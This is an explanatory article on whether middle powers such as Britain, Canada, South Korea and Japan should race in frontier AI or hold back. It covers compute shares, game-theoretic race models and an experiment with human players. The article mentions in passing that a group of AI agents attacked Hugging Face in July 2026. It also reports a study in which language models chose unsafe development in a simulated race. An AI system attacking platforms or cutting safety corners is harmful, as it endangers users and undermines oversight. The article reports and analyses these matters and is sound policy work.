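# Middle powers and the AI race: whether to slow down or keep pace

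## Middle powers, frontier AI and the options open to them

Middle powers are states that can influence world affairs but not dominate them. The United States and China dominate artificial intelligence (AI), and their companies build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Britain, Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, India and Australia have the money, researchers or markets to matter, but none builds a leading system. Their governments must decide whether to try to keep up with the two leaders or to hold back, and perhaps press others to hold back too. Keeping up is expensive and may add to the haste that makes the technology dangerous, but holding back may leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers it cannot influence.

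### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on what it means. Some define middle powers by economic and military strength, as the tier of states below the great powers. Others define them by behaviour, as states that work through international institutions, build coalitions and mediate between stronger states. Canada, whose leaders adopted the label after the Second World War, fits both definitions. Most states are harder to classify. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so many scholars class them as great powers, and India and Japan appear on lists of both great and middle powers.

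Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional standing or rule-making. Its threshold for "frontier" comes from a 2025 Californian law, which sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations used to train a model. Published estimates put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold, but both train and release general-purpose models, so the two countries are boundary cases. Britain is another, since DeepMind began there but now belongs to Google. The definition also includes Kenya and Nigeria because of the demanding rules they are drafting. For the question of whether to race or slow down, it is more useful to define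 a middle power more narrowly, as a state with strong institutions, industry or armed forces that does not itself develop frontier AI.

The European Union often acts like a state in AI, though it is not one. It has a single AI law, and the consultancy BCG (2026) rates it the strongest of the middle powers. But its members keep their own armies, so the bloc counts for much less in military AI. The Gulf states are entering the field by investing capital and building data centres, including a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among states that are "arguably" middle powers, so the label does not imply democracy. Taiwan is the hardest to classify. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*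 (2026). That gives the island a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few firms or countries can perform and that others cannot quickly replace. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it has no seat in the UN bodies where middle powers usually do their work.

### How far ahead the two leaders are

The United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. In 2024 the two countries together released 73 cutting-edge models, and the rest of the world released 13. The capacity figure matches an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that, in May 2025, the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China for 15 percent.

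Newer data shift the shares somewhat. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an analysis of customs records from October 2026, which found that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for other countries, more than the older figure did, although the two methods differ. These shares are based on where chips are located, and a data centre in Europe or the Gulf may well belong to one of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, on Epoch AI's estimate. That figure excludes smuggled chips, a serious omission because Epoch AI's own median estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's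 computing power.

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models released in the United States in 2025, 30 in China and 5 in South Korea. Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong had one each. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major area. The combined American and Chinese total of 80 is higher than ECFR's 73 for the previous year, but this does not show growth, because such counts change as compilers add older models. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", so South Korea's five models do not put it level with any developer in California.

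Money accounts for much of the gap between middle powers and the two leading countries. Capital spending by the top American technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, against $63 billion in China, and BCG expects the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The EU's InvestAI programme totals €200 billion over several years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own, which is hard to dispute given these figures.

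### What "keeping pace" and "slowing down" can mean

A government that wants to keep pace has to decide what it wants to keep pace with. Interviewed by Kliment in *What is the “AI race” anyway?*, Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group described several races happening at once: the United States leads in building the most capable models, China in getting people around the world to use its models, and Europe in writing rules.

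The most ambitious option is to build frontier models. ECFR recommends that middle powers form a club to do this, pooling their research, computing power and data. France and Germany announced a joint Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025. Supporters favour building these models because it would give states sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state controls and others cannot withdraw.

A cheaper option is to be a fast follower, reproducing frontier capabilities some months later, as Chinese developers already do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about 6 to 7 months behind American developers, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from the leaders, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or reusing methods that American laboratories have already proven. A short lag is weak evidence that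 a follower can afford the next step. Mistral has stayed roughly 3 to 10 months behind, on BCG's figures, but in early 2026 it had about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue and stood sixteenth in a ranking of AI laboratories.

Other governments concentrate on adopting AI rather than building models. They can buy access to American systems or run open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can use them. How well this works depends on the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, calls the frontier premium. If the premium is small, a country that adopts quickly loses little by not building. If it is large and progress is fast, the country needs a way to ensure that the United States keeps selling. The paper therefore advises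 looking for chokepoints, such as the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. South Korea controls about 80 percent of the world's supply.

Keeping pace can also mean fielding military AI, where middle powers are closer to the leaders. Ukraine and Turkey produce drones in large numbers, though neither has built a leading general-purpose model. A state can therefore compete strongly in weapons without developing frontier AI.

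"Slowing down" has an equally wide range of meanings. At its mildest, it means that a government leaves frontier development to others, either by choice or because it never makes a decision. Winter-Levy notes that many governments have yet to make any serious moves.

A government can go further and regulate at home. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty AI middle powers, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. So far, most of this regulation can do little to slow a frontier developer.

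A state can also declare a moratorium, a halt to a defined kind of AI development. Middle powers do so little of the world's frontier work that a halt by one of them would leave the total almost unchanged. They would give up more by halting military AI, where they have programmes to stop.

The remaining option is to press others to slow down, where a state without frontier developers might hope to have a larger effect. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement that 22 political leaders endorsed. The statement calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The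 organisers chose not to call for a slowdown or a pause, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

A government can combine these policies, as Norway has done. Seven weeks after Støre launched the September appeal, which Britain had not signed, a Norwegian minister met his British counterpart and agreed to explore cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers computing infrastructure, the joint development of AI-enabled defence capabilities, AI testing and international governance. The November text only commits the two ministers to explore these things, but Norway wanted tighter control of frontier AI, more computing power and better military AI in the same autumn.

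### The security dilemma and two games

A government may fear an AI race and still feel that it has to take part. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer, those steps make its rivals less safe, the rivals respond in kind, and all of them end up less safe than before. This can happen even when no state has hostile intentions. A state can use the same AI system to fix flaws in its own country's networks or to attack a rival's, and the rival cannot tell from outside which use the state intends.

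Two simple games describe different versions of the problem. In each, two states, A and B, choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how each state ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
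| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

The trust game, also called a stag hunt, changes one thing. Joint restraint now ranks above winning alone:

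| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to hold back if B does, and races only for fear that B will not. Both outcomes on the diagonal are stable, because neither side has a reason to switch if both hold back or if both race. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If the numbers measure real value and not just rank, and *p* is the probability that B holds back, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives racing an advantage of exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so A would race however confident it was that B would hold back.

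A government's approach to the AI race depends on how it ranks winning alone against joint restraint. If it expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other actors, it will probably rank winning alone first. It will then see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which only penalties or rewards can change. If it instead expects a hurried winner to suffer loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and can no longer be stopped, it will prefer joint restraint, and credible inspection may be enough to secure it.

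At the frontier, A and B are the United States and China. A middle power acting alone hardly changes either country's payoffs, so neither table describes its choice very well. Even formal race models that allow for more players have to treat it as a weak competitor. It may still influence what the two leaders believe about each other, for example by helping to verify an agreement. In military AI, where its rival may be a neighbour of similar strength, the tables apply to it directly.

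### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 a middle power could put off the decision and buy whatever American companies sold. That option became less reliable in June, when the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. In July a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the software platform Hugging Face, an attack that the September appeal cites. American companies delayed releases and paused some of their work during the year, which made slowing down a practical subject for governments too.

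The United States is recruiting partners for a supply-chain group named Pax Silica, and China is recruiting members for the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it founded. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. The US State Department says a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives that advance a competing vision.

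## What kind of dilemma it is

People who argue for racing usually say that somebody else will build the technology anyway, and that it would be worse if a rival built it first. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that view. Some researchers who have modelled the race formally reject it too. Their models can show which beliefs about how bad a catastrophe or a defeat would be make racing the best choice, and whether the answer changes for a state far behind. The models cannot settle how bad either outcome would be.

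### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

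A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and let *e* be the level of enmity between teams. The runner-up can still win by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to that level, where the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. (If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can choose complete safety without being undercut.)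 With a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster when enmity is greatest and a 40 percent risk when enmity is half that.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two then tend to be closer together. With μ and *e* both at 1, the formulas give an average risk of disaster of 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. But in these averages every team is equally likely to come first, which is not true of a middle power. If everyone knows that a team is third, that team has no effect on the risk, since only the gap between the top two matters.

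Extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent for two teams to 4.0 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With μ and *e* at 1, two teams that know nothing run a 50 percent risk, compared with 67 percent when both know their own and each other's capability. If this were right, governments that publish how far ahead or behind they are would make the race more dangerous.

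### Luck and laggards

In that model the best score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and the probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)]

where exp is the exponential function and *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a better performance leads to victory. A state one point behind has a 27 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and less than one chance in 20,000 if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then improves a state's odds a great deal.

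Luck also changes the finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may cut safety drastically to win if they are close, or compete less if they are far apart. A state that knows it is far behind may give up the race altogether. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a laggard will use a technology before it has learned to do so safely. A laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, holds off unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard close behind the leader is willing to use the technology unsafely. In frontier AI, China is much closer to this position than Canada or Japan. But a middle power could easily be in this position in military AI.

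### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing defeats itself. They accept its two main assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans in virtually all economically important fields, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

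If both are true, a state that sees its rival about to succeed has good reason to attack first, and Katzke and Futerman name data centres and chip factories as possible targets. ASI would also be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. Even a state that kept control would give a few people so much power that its democracy might not survive. For a state that understands these dangers, the race is a trust game, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could resolve it.

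Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap because they take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that puts the probability at 1 percent, and doubts that its rivals would attack, can still prefer winning alone to joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman also concede that AI might spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did. In that case, no state would gain a decisive advantage by being first, and others could keep up by developing and adopting AI themselves. Middle powers would therefore have less reason to fear the race or to join it.

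In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, present a model in which the type of game depends on the payoffs. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

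A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and bears the shared cost *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust game. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the shared cost below 1.6 and in a trust game if they put it above.

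For a middle power, the important number is *B*, the value of AI that somebody else developed first. A fast follower might get nearly as much as the leader for much less money. Abraham and colleagues mention this second-mover advantage but leave it out of their model. If *B* were larger than *A*, holding back would be the better choice under their formula, whatever the rival did.

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and they earn smaller returns along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development earns more in the meantime than haste. Root (2026) finds in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

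*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the race is already under way and each state is deciding when to deploy. A catastrophe ruins both states whoever causes it, and if there is no catastrophe, the state that deploys second gets almost nothing. Because a state loses as much from a rival's catastrophe as from its own, that loss cancels out when it compares deploying with waiting. A larger catastrophe therefore does not make either state wait. It only widens the range of conditions in which rational states deploy at an expected loss.

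Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues ask whether two states will start racing, whereas each state in Tan's model assumes that the other is already accelerating. Fear of catastrophe might therefore prevent a race from starting but fail to stop one already under way. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the racers. The pauses by American companies in 2026 are some evidence against this, although none of those companies left the race.

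The cancellation depends heavily on assuming that the runner-up gets almost nothing. Tan finds that sharing the prize would restore caution. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reached a similar result with Armstrong's model, in which pledging to give away part of the winnings works like reducing enmity.

### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on ASI would serve a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The mathematics is simple enough for readers to check.

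Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A pausing state has a safety level *s* of 1. A racing state has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the figure is only a rough guess. Four other variables describe the situation:

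- Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, and at 1 it gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more the outcome depends on luck.

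If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds by a factor of exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. The expected payoff to state *i*, facing state *j*, is

EUᵢ = Pr(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + Pr(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

The first bracket is the value of winning, less the risk of catastrophe that the state itself creates. The second is the value of losing to a rival that stays in control, less the risk that the rival creates. Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives four thresholds. Each is the value of *C* at which a state switches to pausing:

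| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | *W*/(1 − *s*) × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × (1 − *P*) − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × [exp(*B*) − 1] × (1 − *P*) − 1 |
| **Laggard** | *W*/(1 − *s*) × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *P* − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *P* − 1 |

The laggard's thresholds are higher because *P* is larger than 1 − *P*. The laggard has less to lose by gambling, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will hold back.

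The thresholds define four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption both states race. In Trust they are content to pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to race. In Safe Harmony both pause. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues present these results as maps. The numbers that follow come from putting values into their formulas. With *s* = 0.85 for a racer, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, *B* is 0.75. Two evenly matched states will each pause if the other does once *C* reaches 0.76, and will pause even against a racer once *C* reaches 2.16. The payoffs to one of them are:

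| | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.526 | 0.475 | 0.272 |
| Both race | 0.350 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.015 |

When *C* is 0.5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 1, the best reply is to do what the rival does, which makes it a trust game. When *C* is 3, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Two governments that agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about which game they are in, if one thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as the other does.

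If the leader has an advantage of 0.4, it wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. Its thresholds fall to −0.58 and −0.25, so it pauses however small the cost of catastrophe, *C*, is. The laggard's thresholds rise to 2.10 and 4.58. Since the leader always pauses, only the first of these applies, and the laggard races if *C* is below 2.10.

States are also harder to restrain when they are confident that effort will bring victory. Lowering the uncertainty, σ, from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the thresholds at parity from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86.

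Setting *C* above 1 is less of an advance on Armstrong's model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Adding *C* to every payoff and then dividing by 1 + *C* gives Armstrong's payoffs, with enmity equal to *W*/(1 + *C*), and changes nobody's choice. In these models, fearing catastrophe more therefore has the same effect on choices as minding defeat less. The Trust and Subversion worlds must come from other features, such as the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing.

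A bigger problem is how the model defines "pause". A state that pauses keeps its chance of building ASI but would build it safely, so a joint pause always ends in a safe win for one state. A real moratorium might leave both states without ASI for many years, which they would probably find less attractive than the pause in the model.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can set up a safety institute and keep racing, as the United States has done.

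### A state with a 1 percent chance

The paper models two superpowers, so applying it to a middle power extends the model. This example uses the same values, with *C* at 1, and assumes that the middle power has a 1 percent chance of beating a single leader if both make the same choice. If both pause, the middle power's payoff is 0.010. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 2.1 percent, and its payoff is 0.021 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.015. Racing raises its payoff by about 0.005, half a percent of the value of a safe win.

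By the formula alone, the middle power should race, but the formula leaves out the cost of racing. Any cost above that half a percent would make holding back the better choice. If a government valued a safe win at $10 trillion, the gain from racing would be worth about $47 billion. That is less than an eighth of what the top American technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025, so a bid with even a 1 percent chance of winning would probably cost more than it was worth. Racing looks a little better if holding back means staying out entirely, because the middle power would then also give up its 1 percent chance. In that case, racing would gain it 0.015, or about $147 billion at the same valuation.

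The result also depends on who the leader is. Setting *W* at 1 means that the middle power gets nothing from somebody else's safe win. A government in Tokyo might see a Chinese victory that way, but is unlikely to see an American one so. With *C* still at 1, the middle power prefers to pause once *W* falls below about 0.57, even if racing costs nothing. At that threshold, it considers the leader's safe success about 43 percent as good as its own.

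The leader's choice affects the middle power far more than the middle power's own choice does. If the leader races, the middle power's payoff falls to about −0.14 whether or not it races too, because it faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe that it can do almost nothing to reduce. The leader's decision changes the middle power's payoff by about 0.155, more than thirty times the 0.005 it could gain by racing against a pausing leader. On these numbers, a middle power should put most of its effort into influencing the leader, if it has any way to do so.

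The leader could also compensate the middle power for holding back and leave both better off, because when the middle power races against a pausing leader, it gains 0.005 and the leader loses 0.014. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact of this kind, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, and none of them fully describes a middle power's position. South Korea, for example, can affect how fast both leaders move through its control over the supply of high-bandwidth memory, without racing itself. The formulas leave out states that supply the racers, host their data centres or help to inspect them. They also leave out alliances, except through the value a state puts on another state's victory. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each country as a single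 rational actor, even though the United States, for instance, holds a presidential election every four years.

They also assume that the race ends when one side builds ASI. In practice the losers might carry on, and their systems might be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which both states affect the risk of disaster, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's influence on safety grows. This matters for fast followers, because a state that copies a dangerous system six months later, with weaker precautions, can still cause harm even if it never had a chance of winning.

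### Whether one more developer adds danger

In the example above, a middle power that races against a pausing leader adds about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the leader is already racing, the middle power adds less than 0.1 points, because the leader is already creating the risk. These figures are small because the middle power almost never wins, but they leave out any response by the leader.

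Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is stable. They rely on Armstrong's result and have not modelled this themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of adding players when the players are companies. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. It gains from arriving early, but a catastrophe destroys the value of every laboratory, and each considers only its own share of that loss. Each laboratory's share shrinks as more join, so each races harder.

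That result assumes that the total hazard for a given research effort does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. Those calculations use illustrative numbers, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

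Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who show that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A middle-power programme might split the pool in this way if it hired researchers and bought chips that would otherwise have gone to American laboratories. If it brought in new public money instead, the pool would grow, and the result would not apply directly. Some of the new money could go into safety research, which might offset part of the added risk.

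Middle powers often favour open models, and Gan's results offer some support for that. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But this works only if every laboratory takes part. One open developer in Paris or Seoul would not end the race among closed developers in California, and its discoveries could help them go faster.

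The danger from keeping pace depends largely on whether the attempt succeeds. The laboratories in Gan's model are equals, as are the teams in Armstrong's averages, but a national programme that stays a long way behind is much more like the third-placed team that changes nothing. If a club of middle powers pooled its money and reached the frontier, it would turn a race between two close rivals into a race among three, which on Armstrong's formulas raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 75 percent.

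## Whether restraint by one party makes others move faster

Opponents of an AI slowdown often say that holding back is worse than useless, because rivals will treat it as an opening. An article by Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, puts the view in its headline. If a rival really goes faster when somebody else stops, a middle power that pauses gives up its own programme and also hastens the danger it hoped to avoid. That argument needs four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

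1. Rivals notice the restraint and believe that it is real.
2. They respond by speeding up.
3. The party that holds back does enough of the world's AI development for its absence to matter.
4. The result is worse than if it had carried on.

### Speeding up, slowing down together and moving abroad

Suppose party A cuts its development effort by one unit, and party B changes its own effort by *r* units because it sees A slow down. Economists call the two efforts strategic substitutes when *r* is positive, meaning B speeds up as A slows down, and strategic complements when *r* is negative, meaning B slows down too. Total effort changes by *r* − 1, so it rises only if *r* is greater than 1. If B adds half a unit in response to A's cut, for example, B speeds up but total effort still falls by half a unit.

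If *r* is zero, B keeps its pace when A slows down, and so catches up. A may dislike that, and it may be what people mean when they call a slowdown a gift to China, but it doesn't make AI arrive any sooner. If A is the leader and pauses, the frontier doesn't advance until B catches up, however fast B is moving.

Displacement is a different process, in which talent and investment move abroad. If Britain banned frontier development on its territory, Google could move DeepMind's researchers from London to California, and American AI development would grow even if nobody at OpenAI or in Washington reacted to the ban. Displacement can normally cancel only the effort that the restrained country gave up, or slightly more if the researchers have better computers abroad. A rival's deliberate response has no such limit. A government worried about displacement can offer its researchers other work at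 home, but one worried about a rival's response has to reassure the rival or reach an agreement with it.

### How people respond to a careful rival

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study of how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited people online, paired them up, and told each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won 100 points.

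The winner, but not the loser, might then lose everything it had earned in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han set a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent for each pair, and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing its earnings.

The data did not support the hypotheses the two had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. (The 10 percent condition was added later.) Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The study's findings about rivals come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In this kind of analysis, researchers look for patterns after collecting the data and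 are more likely to be misled by chance.

The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. By the study's estimates, a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe.

Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, though the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. The estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in another version of the analysis (p = 0.113). The pattern did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

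This supports one half of the argument against restraint. People who fall behind seem more willing to cut corners, so a party that holds back alone will probably find it hard to continue. But the results count against the other half, that restraint makes *rivals* speed up. Players were less likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent made a careful move, and if anything less likely when they were ahead, so *r*, as used above, was negative.

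The points in each round cannot explain this, because Unsafe earned the same extra 1.4 either way. Many players may have been copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, and found that the best strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10 percent it was to always play Unsafe, and at 90 percent it was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. At 60 percent it was to start Unsafe and then copy. Two players who both do that stay Unsafe for the whole race, so copying can spread unsafe play as well as safe play.

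In the experiment, a reckless player risked only its own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt careful and careless countries alike. Shared risk might strengthen restraint, because each player would have a direct interest in keeping the other safe. It might also make caution seem pointless, as in Tan's model, where a state that waits can still be ruined by its rival's accident. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. It also had no player in the position of a middle power, because both players had the same chance of winning.

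In a follow-up by a team that included both of the original researchers, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the race with seven language models instead of people, and with two to five players. It first used 41 test questions to check whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate its expected payoff. Supplying the correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change a model's later choices, even though the rules stayed the same.

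The models reacted to their opponents' moves in different ways, even some that had similar overall rates of unsafe play. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player did not change behaviour in any consistent direction. These results are very weak evidence of how governments would react, and are mainly a reason not to use simulated players to find out.

### When a leader can afford to wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two rival firms that can each change speed at any time, between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

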